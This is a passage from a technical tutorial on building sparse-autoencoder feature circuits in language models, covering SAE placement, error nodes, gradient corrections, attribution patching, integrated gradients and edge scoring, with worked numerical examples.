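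The rule also affects what a gradient can predict. A coefficient grows smoothly from zero under ReLU but jumps under the other two rules. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that changing one feature often changes which features a TopK SAE selects at the next layer.

### Where to attach an SAE

Suppose a model has just read "The athlete that the managers like" and has to predict a singular verb. A residual-stream SAE at the last position might have an active feature for a singular subject. This would show that the information is present at that point in the model, but not how it got there. If the same information appeared in a feature of an attention layer's output, it would show that the layer had brought it from another position. A feature of an MLP layer's output would show something the layer produced at the last position, such as a preference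 for singular verbs.

A graph with only residual-stream features can't separate the contributions of attention and the MLP within a layer. It can also contain long chains, because each layer's SAE has its own set of features. If information about the subject stays in the stream for ten layers, it may appear as ten different nodes. However, a residual-stream SAE covers everything that passes from one layer to the next, while SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs cover only what each layer adds.

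Marks and colleagues attach their attention SAEs after the matrix that combines the heads, so the layer adds a feature's direction directly to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues attach theirs before that matrix, to the concatenated outputs of all the heads. A feature's direction then has a separate block of numbers for each head, so one can see which heads contribute to it. To find what such a feature adds to the stream, one has to apply the combining matrix and, in Gemma 2, a normalisation step.

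Attaching an SAE to an MLP's output doesn't simplify the MLP itself. The graph shows features entering and leaving the layer, but the nonlinear computation between them is unchanged. Transcoders address this by replacing the MLP layer with a sparse network.

Reconstruction errors increase a model's loss most in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose more with residual-stream SAEs than with attention or MLP SAEs, although all three kinds left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained. They suggest that this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is small relative to the whole stream. The tables of Marks and colleagues show the same pattern in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, where the loss rises by 0.01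 to 0.05 with attention SAEs, 0.06 to 0.15 with MLP SAEs, and 0.24 to 0.58 with residual-stream SAEs.

### Writing the decomposition back into the model

Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ would mean explaining a slightly damaged model. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues keep the error and write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $b$ is the decoder's bias and $\epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$ is the error. At each layer with an SAE, the forward pass then goes as follows:

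1. Compute $x$ as usual.
2. Run the encoder to get the coefficients $f_i$, and the decoder to get $\hat{x}$.
3. Subtract $\hat{x}$ from $x$ to get the error.
4. Overwrite $x$ with the sum on the right-hand side, and carry on with the rest of the model.

Apart from rounding, step 4 replaces $x$ with itself. Every later activation and every logit stays the same, however bad the SAE is.

PyTorch, the software library that Marks and colleagues use, records how the numbers were calculated so that it can run the backward pass. Attaching the SAE changes this record. If the SAE only runs alongside the model, no later operation uses $f_i$, so the metric has no gradient with respect to it. After step 4, every later operation depends on the coefficients and the error, and the backward pass computes a gradient for each of them.

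Researchers can also now set each coefficient. Setting $f_i$ to zero in the sum removes $f_i v_i$ from the activation and leaves the other features and the error unchanged. Liu and Deng note that this is the same as subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream once.

A feature node at one position is a single number with a direction that stays the same on every input, while the error node is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, whose direction varies from input to input. Researchers can measure the error's effect, but they can't label it by looking at texts that activate it. If the effect is large, the circuit depends on something that its features don't explain.

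### Two corrections to the backward pass

Written in the obvious way, this code gives every feature a gradient of zero. Call the original activation $x^u$, for upstream, and the rewritten copy $x^d$, for downstream. They have the same value, but the record contains both:

$$x^d = \hat{x} + (x^u - \hat{x})$$

Raising $f_i$ by a small amount raises the first $\hat{x}$ in the direction $v_i$. It also raises the second $\hat{x}$, which lowers the error by exactly as much:

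$$\frac{\partial x^d}{\partial f_i} = v_i - v_i = 0$$

Suppose the activation is a single number, 10, and the SAE reconstructs 7 of it, leaving an error of 3. If a larger coefficient raises the reconstruction to 8, the recorded formula recalculates the error as 2 and the total is still 10, so under that formula no feature can affect the total or anything computed from it.

Marks and colleagues fix this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a quantity's value in the forward pass but treat it as a constant in the backward pass. They apply it to the error:

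$$x^d = \hat{x} + \text{stopgrad}(x^u - \hat{x})$$

Now $\partial x^d / \partial f_i = v_i$. In the single-number example, when the reconstruction rises to 8, the error stays at 3 and the total rises to 11. This matches the experiment the gradient is meant to approximate, which changes one feature and holds the error fixed.

The stop-gradient creates a new problem for nodes in earlier layers, whose gradients have to pass backwards through the SAE. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the reconstruction, the matrix of derivatives of $\hat{x}$ with respect to $x^u$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of $x^d$ with respect to $x^u$ is

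$$J + (I - J) = I$$

which is correct, since the two are always equal. The term $I - J$ comes from the error. Treating the error as a constant removes that term and leaves only $J$, so the gradient reaches earlier layers only through the active features. The residual-stream SAEs of Marks and colleagues have on average between 54 and 108 active features, in a space of 512 dimensions. Most directions in the gradient would be lost at the first SAE it passed through, and each further SAE would distort it again.

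Their remedy is a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they overwrite the gradient at the original activation with the gradient at the copy:

$$\nabla_{x^u} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x^d} m$$

This puts the identity matrix back in place of $J$, so the gradients in earlier layers are the same as in the unmodified model. A feature in layer 1 then gets credit for all its later effects, including those that pass through the error at layer 2. The definition of the indirect effect requires this, because the effect is measured after recomputing everything downstream of the node, including later errors.

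### The shortcut

The same gradients are available without inserting anything. Since $x$ changes by $v_i$ for each unit of $f_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i, \qquad \nabla_{\epsilon} m = \nabla_x m$$

To find each feature's gradient, one can run the original model, take the ordinary gradient at $x$, and compute its dot product with the feature's direction. For example, if the gradient at $x$ is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the feature's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the feature's gradient is $0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$. If the feature's coefficient falls from 3 to 0, the estimated change in the metric is $-3 \times 0.14 = -0.42$.

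Marks and colleagues describe this alternative but don't use it. It gives the same answer as their method with both corrections, so comparing the two is an easy way to find bugs. An experiment that actually changes a coefficient still has to write the result back into the model.

The encoder doesn't appear in the formula for a feature's gradient, so a feature that is inactive on the clean input still has a gradient, and attribution patching can score a feature that is active only on the patch input. Two features with nearly the same direction have nearly the same gradient, so any difference between their scores must come mostly from how much their coefficients change. Rescaling a feature's direction $v_i$ doesn't change its score, because doubling the length of $v_i$ doubles the gradient and halves the coefficient.

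### Two set-ups compared

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope instead of training their own, which takes a lot of compute.

| | Marks and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Gemma-2-2B, 26 layers |
| Where the SAEs sit | Embeddings, and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer | Residual stream after every layer |
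| Number of SAEs | 19 | 26 |
| Features in each | 32,768, or 64 times the activation's dimension | 16,384, or about 7 times the activation's dimension |
| Features in total | About 620,000 | 425,984 |
| Rule for active features | ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | JumpReLU, trained with an L0 penalty |
| Average active features per token | 3 to 215, depending on the site | As close to 100 as the released SAEs allow |
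| Variance unexplained | 1 to 17 per cent | 6 to 53 per cent |

Marks and colleagues give a range of 1 to 15 per cent in their main text, but their appendix lists 17 per cent for the attention output of layer 4.

The smaller model, Pythia-70M, has the more detailed graph. Its circuits can show a feature passing from the residual stream through a particular MLP layer and back. In the Gemma graph, the edges from one residual-stream feature to the next combine everything that attention and the MLP do within a layer, without showing the separate steps.

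The difference in unexplained variance is more serious. On Li and Subramani's task prompts, such as sums and multiple-choice questions, it rose from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22, where the error node therefore accounts for more than half of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues had trained the SAEs on general text like that used to train the model, and prompts in a fixed format may be too different from it. The SAEs' training data also left out the special token that opens each sequence, so there is no reason to expect a good reconstruction at that position.

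The two studies also treat errors differently. Li and Subramani compute each error on the clean input and keep it fixed while they switch features off. When they switch off an early feature, a later layer can therefore pass on only the part of the change that its SAE's features capture. An exact calculation of the indirect effect would let the later error change too.

A third arrangement attaches SAEs only to MLP outputs. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used one SAE per layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,384 features and a TopK activation with $K = 32$. The paper attributes these SAEs to Gemma Scope and places them before the normalisation that follows the MLP. However, Lieberum and colleagues describe the Gemma Scope SAEs as JumpReLU, with the MLP ones placed after that normalisation. Anyone repeating the study would need to find out which SAEs it used, because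 an SAE attached on the wrong side of a normalisation step receives activations of the wrong scale.

### Checking an SAE before relying on it

Lieberum and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure SAE quality. Researchers commonly use four metrics, each of which can be misleading alone.

The variance explained is $1 - \text{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\text{Var}(x)$. It measures how close the reconstruction is, but not whether the missing part matters to the model's computation.

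L0 is the average number of active features per token. A lower L0 makes a circuit easier to read but usually increases reconstruction error, so comparing the reconstruction errors of two SAEs is only fair if they have a similar L0.

The share of features that are live, meaning ever active, depends heavily on how much text one checks. Marks and colleagues count a feature as live if it is active at least once in 512 tokens, and by this measure only 12 to 45 per cent of their features are live. An earlier version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as dead only after 10 million tokens without activity. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 512 tokens, so many of the features that look dead in Pythia-70M may just be rare. Features can also be active too often. Rajamanoharan and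 colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have some features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, though these made up less than 0.06 per cent of the features in an SAE with about 131,000.

The loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Let $L$ be the model's usual loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and $L_0$ its loss with $x$ set to zero. Then

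$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

Three of the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained show how far these measures can disagree:

| SAE | Variance explained | L0 | Live features | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 132 | 14% | 0.01 | 95% |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 88 | 31% | 0.11 | 88% |
| Residual stream, layer 5 | 90% | 72 | 45% | 0.55 | 92% |

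The MLP SAE has the best reconstruction of the three but recovers the least loss, so the 1 per cent of variance it misses must matter disproportionately. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) suggest a likely cause in *Features that Make a Difference*. Ordinary training rewards an SAE only for matching activation values, so it tends to neglect features with small values but a strong influence on the output. Their alternative also uses gradients to choose which features are active, and its reconstructions preserve more of the model's performance at the same sparsity.

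The percentages of loss recovered are hard to compare between sites. The attention and residual-stream SAEs recover similar shares, but the residual-stream SAE raises the loss 55 times as much. Setting the attention output of layer 4 to zero raises the loss by only about 0.2, whereas setting the residual stream to zero raises it by about 7, so recovering 92 per cent of that still leaves an increase of 0.55. An increase of that size lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token by about 42 per cent. It is better to report the increase in loss along with the percentage.

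All of these are averages over general text, and an SAE with good averages can still miss the one feature a behaviour depends on. The Gemma-2-2B figures are a reason to measure the variance explained again on the prompts under study. Marks and colleagues also noticed that circuits built with better SAEs assigned a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes. They suggested using that share as a measure of SAE quality, which has the advantage of testing the SAE on the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

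## Scoring each feature's effect on the output

A feature's score is its gradient multiplied by a change in its coefficient. Researchers have to choose what to change the coefficient to, which metric to differentiate, and how to combine scores from different prompts. These choices affect which features end up in the circuit, and Marks and colleagues made different ones for verb agreement than for ordinary text.

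### What to replace a feature's value with

Marks and colleagues used paired prompts for verb agreement and set features to zero for ordinary text. The two comparisons find different features, as these invented values show:

| Feature | Value on "The teacher" | Value on "The teachers" | Change if patched | Change if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Plural noun | 0 | 3 | +3 | 0 |
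| A verb comes next | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Scoring with the pair leaves out the feature for an upcoming verb, while scoring with the single prompt leaves out the plural feature. A circuit from single prompts also tends to include more general-purpose features, because any active feature can get a score.

When the new value is zero, the score is minus the coefficient times the gradient. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input applied to a feature inside the network. Gradient × input is an older method for finding which pixels or words matter to a prediction. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put the two methods in the same class in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

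Hanna and Mueller (2024) argue in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that zero is a reasonable replacement value for an SAE feature, because a feature is non-zero only when it moves the activation away from its mean. This argument is weaker for features that are active on a large share of tokens. Zero would be an arbitrary replacement for a neuron, which may rarely be near zero in normal use. Setting an error node to zero makes the model continue from the SAE's reconstruction at that position.

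### Choosing the metric

For the agreement task, Marks and colleagues use the log probability of the verb that fits the patch prompt minus that of the verb that fits the clean prompt. If the clean prompt is "The parents", the metric is log P("is") − log P("are"). If the metric were always plural minus singular, effects could cancel in data that contained pairs in both directions. Patching a plural-noun feature might raise that metric by 3 when the clean prompt is singular and lower it by 3 when the clean prompt is plural, for an average of zero. With their metric, both effects are positive.

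Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) stress in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the metric and the patch input together define the task. For example, if the patch input for the indirect-object task replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is only part of how it produces the right name.

Ordinary text has no specific wrong answer to compare with the right one, so Marks and colleagues used $m = -\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the token that actually came next. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, $y$ was the correct label. This metric is a loss, so a positive effect means that removing the feature makes the right answer less likely.

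The loss is nearly flat when the model is confident. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the right one leads by 5 logits, and a single feature supplies the whole lead. The right token has a probability of 99.3 per cent. Without the feature it would have 50 per cent, and the loss would rise by 0.69. The gradient at the clean value gives an estimate of only 0.03. The estimate would be exact if the metric were the logit difference, because that difference depends linearly on the feature.

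Hanna and Mueller needed a metric for garden path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. If a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma next suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They used the probability of the token that fits the misleading reading minus the probability of "was". In one of their three sentence types, Pythia-70M gave both tokens a low probability, so they left that type out of the feature analysis. Gradients can still be computed when the model hardly ever predicts either token, but the resulting scores explain very little of its behaviour.

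Papers also differ on signs. The indirect effect is the new metric minus the old one, so a feature that supports the misleading reading should have a negative score. It does in Hanna and Mueller's circuit diagram, but their printed formula multiplies the gradient by the old value minus the new one, which gives the opposite sign. Mueller and colleagues print the formula the same way. Anyone comparing scores between papers should first check the sign on a feature whose effect is obvious.

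### From prompts to a list of nodes

Marks and colleagues score the nodes as follows:

1. Run the model with its SAEs on the clean and patch prompts, and store every feature coefficient and every error. With single prompts, run only the clean one and use zero as the patch value.
2. Run backwards from the metric on the clean prompt to get its gradient at every node.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by its patch value minus its clean value. For an error node, which is a vector, take the dot product.
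4. Repeat this for every example and average the scores. If the text follows no template, add up each feature's scores over all token positions before averaging.
5. Keep the nodes whose average has an absolute value above a threshold $T_N$.

In templated data, each position plays the same role in every example, so Marks and colleagues keep the scores for each position separate. In free text, the tenth token might be a verb in one example and a comma in the next, and averaging the scores at that position across examples would be meaningless, so for free text they add together each feature's effects at all positions and include the feature in the circuit only once.

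Adding up positions can both hide features and bring them in. Here are three invented features, with scores already averaged over examples and a threshold of 0.1:

| Feature | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Kept if positions are separate | Sum | Kept if summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | At position 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | −0.30 | At both positions | 0 | No |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | No | 0.12 | Yes |

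Feature B affects the output at both positions, but its scores cancel when summed, so the circuit leaves it out. Scores with opposite signs on different examples can cancel in the same way, even in templated data.

An average can also describe very few of the individual examples. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the top 10 per cent of nodes, and measured the share of its nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9 per cent when they were single MLP neurons. Their preliminary evidence on features suggests that using features doesn't solve the problem. It is therefore worth counting how many examples each feature matters in before labeling the features in an averaged circuit.

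The threshold is in the units of the metric. Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 on a log-probability difference, where a score of 0.1 means that the feature changes the odds between the two verbs by about 10 per cent. They kept 86 nodes at that threshold for agreement across a relative clause. Hanna and Mueller also used 0.1, but on a difference of probabilities, where it means a change of ten percentage points.

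Mueller and colleagues recommend selecting by the score's absolute value to explain everything the model does on a task. To find only the parts that help, they select by the signed score.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Steps 2 and 3 are attribution patching, which uses only the gradient at the clean value. Because Pythia-70M is small, Marks and colleagues could afford integrated gradients. They set the node to $N = 10$ values between patch and clean, take the gradient at each, and use the average:

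$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m \,\Big|_{a \,=\, a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}$$

If only this node changes, the estimate approaches the exact effect as $N$ grows, because integrating a derivative along a path gives the total change.

The formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* omits the factor $1/N$. With $N = 10$, code that followed it would make every score ten times too large. The ranking would be the same, but a threshold of 0.1 would admit features with an estimated effect of 0.01. Hanna and Mueller include the factor, but their sum runs from 0 to $K$, so with $K = 10$ they divide the sum of eleven gradients by ten. When the metric is linear in the feature, the result is 10 per cent too large.

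Suppose an upstream feature $u$ affects a downstream feature $d$, which affects the metric:

$$d = \text{ReLU}(1.5u - 1), \qquad m = 0.5d$$

On the clean input, $u$ is 2, so $d = 2$ and $m = 1$. Setting $u$ to 0 makes $1.5u - 1$ negative, so $d$ and $m$ are both 0 and the true effect is −1.

The gradient of $m$ with respect to $u$ is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ when $u$ is above 2/3, and zero below that. Attribution patching uses the gradient at $u = 2$ and gives $0.75 \times (0 - 2) = -1.5$. This overestimates the drop in $m$ because it applies the same gradient all the way to $u = 0$, although $m$ stops falling when $d$ switches off.

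Integrated gradients with ten points evaluates the gradient at $u = 0, 0.2, 0.4, \dots, 1.8$. It is 0.75 at the six points from 0.8 upwards and zero at the other four, so the average is 0.45.

| Method | Average gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 0.45 | −0.9 |
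| Integrated gradients, 100 points | 0.495 | −0.99 |

The ten-point estimate is slightly too small because the points include the patch end of the path but not the clean end. Using one point therefore doesn't reduce the method to attribution patching, because it takes the gradient only at the patch value, which is zero here. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out the same problem in the *MIB* version of EAP-IG.

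Attribution patching does worse in the opposite direction. If $u$ is 0 on the clean input and 2 on the patch input, the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the estimate is also zero, but the true effect is +1. The feature would be left out of the circuit. Ten-point integrated gradients estimates the effect as 1.05. In the earlier example of a confident model, using this method raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.81, where the true value is 0.69.

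### Moving one layer or the whole input

In EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues blend token embeddings instead of activations, so all the activations change together and a feature may not move in a straight line from its clean value to its patch value. Adding more points therefore doesn't make the feature's score converge on the effect of changing that feature alone. EAP-IG also needs a second input to blend with, whereas Marks and colleagues can move a feature towards zero on a single prompt.

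Blending activations takes more compute because each layer needs its own runs. Marks and colleagues report that the extra compute is proportional to $N$ and to the depth of the network. With $N = 10$ points and 19 SAEs, scoring about 620,000 features takes at most 190 forward and backward passes per example.

The estimate takes this little compute only if all the features of one SAE move together in the same run, so it can differ from the effect of changing one feature. Suppose the metric is the product of two features in the same layer, and both fall from 1 to 0. Setting either one to zero alone changes the metric by −1. If both move together, the gradient at each feature shrinks as the other feature does, and each score approaches −0.5 as the number of points grows. The two scores add up to the effect of removing both features, but each understates the effect of removing one. Attribution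 patching would give the exact effect of removing one feature here, because it holds the other at its clean value.

Averaging usually helps. Mueller and colleagues scored single entries of a model's activation vectors with and without averaging, and measured how far the resulting circuits' behaviour was from the full model's behaviour. Averaging over five points reduced the distance in ten of eleven combinations of model and task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested different numbers of points on the same benchmark. Using ten points raised the node-level method's average score from 0.29 to 0.47, and thirty gave 0.46. For edges between larger components, extra points made almost no difference.

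### How close the estimates came

Marks and colleagues took 30 inputs from the relative-clause agreement task and measured the exact effects of features and errors at each token position. Attribution patching was generally accurate but sometimes underestimated these effects, most clearly in the layer 0 MLP and the early layers' residual stream. Integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates there, so the researchers used it for their circuits.

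One likely reason the scores fail in early layers is that a change there passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates, because a feature scored too low never enters the circuit and nobody looks at it again. After scoring, a researcher can check the estimates by exactly patching the top features and a sample of low-scoring features from the early layers.

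This check covered one task in one small model, and agreement has varied widely in other studies. Syed and colleagues found only a weak match for edges between components. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching in two models that control robots from images and instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, where it was not statistically significant. Good agreement in Pythia-70M therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement in another model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2 to four components, so the errors may be concentrated in a few places.

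### What a score says about a feature

A score estimates a feature's indirect effect on the output for these prompts, but it doesn't show what the feature represents. Hanna and Mueller found that some of the important features for garden path sentences detect the ends of subordinate clauses, while others detect only single words, such as "the". They also found features whose scores had opposite signs active on the same sentence, and concluded that the model gives some weight to both readings at once.

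A part of the network can score highly without being specific to the task. When Li and Subramani disabled the heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG had selected for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they disabled the circuits for other tasks. MLP neurons were much more specific to their task. The same comparison is worth making for features, since a feature that detects the start of a sentence could score highly on almost any task.

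The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. The two methods' component scores had a rank correlation of 0.36, and on average their circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

Even exact scores would measure the effect of one feature at a time, so two features that can each replace the other would both score zero. Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching of edges didn't always give the best circuits. They suggest that one explanation is that patching edges one at a time misses this kind of redundancy, and another is that they could patch fewer examples exactly.

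For a similar reason, the scores don't divide the behaviour into shares. Suppose feature A switches on feature B, and B raises the metric by 1. Removing either feature lowers the metric by 1, so each has a score of −1. The scores add up to −2, but removing both features lowers the metric by only 1. Two features that each raised the metric by 1 independently would have the same scores. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much A affects B.

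## Scoring the connections between features

An edge score estimates how much of an upstream feature's effect on the metric passes through a particular downstream feature. Two features can both be important without being connected. In verb agreement, for example, one feature might respond to a plural subject and another to the start of a relative clause. If each influences the verb separately, removing one leaves the other's coefficient unchanged, and the graph should have no edge between them. Layer order doesn't show whether two features are connected, because an important feature in layer 4 may get its value from something other than the important feature in layer 2.

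In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit whose explanation depends on its edges. They adapted the method of Marks and colleagues to Gemma-1 2B, a model about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. Their prompts were lists such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", which convey the task of giving the opposite only through examples. Some of the important features, called task-execution features, are active almost entirely on the arrows, just before an answer. Others, called task-detection features, are active earlier, at points where an example is complete. A list of node scores would include both kinds but wouldn't show how they are connected. The detection features activate the execution features through the attention and MLP layers. When the researchers disabled the directions of the detection features,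 the execution features stopped working too.

### Three factors

Let $u$ be the coefficient of an upstream feature and $d$ the coefficient of a downstream one. To measure the effect of the edge exactly, one would patch $u$ in the clean run and record the new value of $d$. One would then set $d$ to that value in a fresh clean run and measure how much the metric changes. Because $u$ keeps its clean value in the second run, the measurement excludes its effects through other routes.

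Gradients can estimate both stages. Patching $u$ changes $d$ by roughly the derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$, times the change in $u$. That change in $d$ then moves the metric by roughly the metric's gradient at $d$, times the change in $d$. Putting the two together gives the edge score of Marks and colleagues:

$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

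Scoring the nodes already gives the gradient at $d$ and the change in $u$, so only the middle factor is left to compute. This takes a backward pass that starts from $d$ instead of from the metric. A single pass gives the derivative of $d$ with respect to every earlier node, so it covers all the edges into $d$.

In the earlier example with $d = \text{ReLU}(1.5u - 1)$ and $m = 0.5d$, where $u$ fell from 2 to 0, the edge from $u$ to $d$ has a score of $0.5 \times 1.5 \times (-2) = -1.5$. This equals the attribution-patching score of $u$, because $u$ has no other route to the metric. When a feature has several routes to the metric, the chain rule divides its score among the edges that leave it.

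The sign of the middle factor shows whether the upstream feature excites or suppresses the downstream one, so it is worth storing separately from the edge score. The edge score can have a different sign. In this example, a higher $u$ gives a higher $d$, but the score is negative because $u$ falls.

The true effect in the example was −1, so the edge score has the same error as attribution patching. Marks and colleagues corrected their node scores with integrated gradients, but their edge formula takes both derivatives only at the clean values, so the edge scores need not add up to the node scores. The evidence for the nodes in their circuits is better than the evidence for the edges. They also checked the accuracy of node scores but not of edge scores, and their faithfulness tests switch off nodes, so the results don't depend on which edges they drew.

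They average edge scores over examples, as they do node scores. For agreement across a relative clause, they kept edges above 0.01, a tenth of their threshold for nodes. A lower threshold for edges makes sense because a feature's effect is divided among its edges to later features. If a feature scores 0.2 and acts equally through ten later features, each edge scores 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 would remove them all.

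### Subtracting the paths in between

The formula works unchanged when no other node lies between $u$ and $d$. This is true of edges from a residual-stream feature to a feature of the attention or MLP layer that reads the stream, and of edges from one of those layer features to the residual stream just after the layer.

An edge from one residual-stream SAE to the next needs a correction. Information about a plural subject can reach the next SAE by staying in the running sum or by passing through an attention or MLP layer. A backward pass from $d$ to $u$ measures all of this together. But the graph already has nodes for the attention and MLP features, with their own edges, so using the total would count their contribution twice. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

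$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \left( \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_{p} \frac{\partial d}{\partial p}\, \frac{\partial p}{\partial u} \right) (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $p$ runs over the nodes between $u$ and $d$. Some of them are error nodes, which are vectors, so in general each term of the sum is a product of Jacobians.

Suppose raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 1.2 in total. It also raises an MLP feature $p$ by 0.5, and each unit of $p$ raises $d$ by 0.8, so $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of the total comes through $p$. The metric's gradient at $d$ is 0.5, and $u$ changes by −2.

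| Route from $u$ to $d$ | Derivative | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All routes together | 1.2 | $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-2) = -1.2$ |
| Through the MLP feature | 0.4 | $0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.4$ |
| Direct | 0.8 | $0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-2) = -0.8$ |

The direct edge scores −0.8, not −1.2, because the remaining −0.4 belongs to the edge from $u$ to $p$. If $p$ affects the metric only through $d$, the gradient at $p$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the edge from $u$ to $p$ scores $0.4 \times 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.4$.

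The edge from $p$ to $d$ may have a different score, because its third factor is the change in $p$ between the two prompts, and $p$ may depend on other features besides $u$. The change in $u$ lowers $p$ by 1, but if $p$ falls by 3 in total, the edge from $p$ to $d$ scores $0.5 \times 0.8 \times (-3) = -1.2$. This score includes all of $p$'s effect through $d$, and only a third of that effect comes from the change in $u$. The score of the last edge in a path therefore doesn't measure the effect of the first node.

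The subtraction can also reveal an edge from $u$ to $d$ that the backward pass alone would miss. If the direct derivative is 0.4 and the MLP feature contributes −0.4, the total is zero because the MLP layer cancels what $u$ put into the stream.

The direct edge includes any effect the sum leaves out, so the sum should also cover the error nodes of the layers in between. If the sum covers only features that passed the node threshold, the effect of many weak MLP features will look like information that stayed in the residual stream.

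The formula also relies on attention and the MLP reading the same stream in parallel, as they do in Pythia models, so that an attention feature can't affect an MLP feature of the same layer. In GPT-2 the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, which creates a path from $u$ through an attention feature and then an MLP feature to $d$. With ordinary backward-pass derivatives, the formula subtracts this path's contribution twice, once for each feature. If the path contributes 0.1 to the total derivative, the direct derivative comes out 0.1 too low. One remedy is to hold the other intermediate nodes fixed when computing $\partial d/\partial p$, so that the sum counts each path only once, at its last intermediate node.

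### When the downstream node is an error

In Pythia-70M, the derivative of an error node with respect to $u$ is a list of 512 numbers. A backward pass has to start from a single number, so computing the list directly would take 512 passes for each error node.

Marks and colleagues avoid this because the edge score doesn't need the whole list. It needs only the list's product with the metric's gradient, which is one number. Write $g$ for the metric's gradient at the error $\epsilon$. If $g$ is constant, one can take the product first and differentiate afterwards:

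$$g \cdot \frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial (g \cdot \epsilon)}{\partial u}$$

The calculation has three steps:

1. Run backwards from the metric to get $g$.
2. Treat $g$ as a constant and take its dot product with the error, which gives a single number $s$.
3. Run backwards from $s$. The gradient at each upstream node is the product of the first two factors of its edge score, and multiplying by the node's change completes the score.

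For example, take an error with two entries, $2u$ and $-u$, and let $g = (0.5, 0.1)$. Then $s = 0.5 \times 2u - 0.1 \times u = 0.9u$, whose derivative is 0.9. Differentiating each entry separately and weighting the results by $g$ also gives $0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.9$, but takes one backward pass per entry. The gradient $g$ must be held constant in step 2 because it was calculated from activations that depend on $u$, and the backward pass would otherwise add a term for how $g$ changes.

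The same method works for an error node between two residual-stream features. One more backward pass gives the gradient of $s$, or of a downstream coefficient, with respect to the intermediate error. The product of the error and this gradient, held constant, is a new number to differentiate.

The code has to switch off the stop-gradient and the pass-through gradient at the downstream SAE, or every edge into that SAE will score zero. The SAE computes its coefficients and its error from the original activation, and these two corrections block the gradients of both with respect to that activation.

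### All the derivatives as one matrix

Li writes the middle factors for a whole pair of SAEs as a single matrix:

$$W = E J D$$

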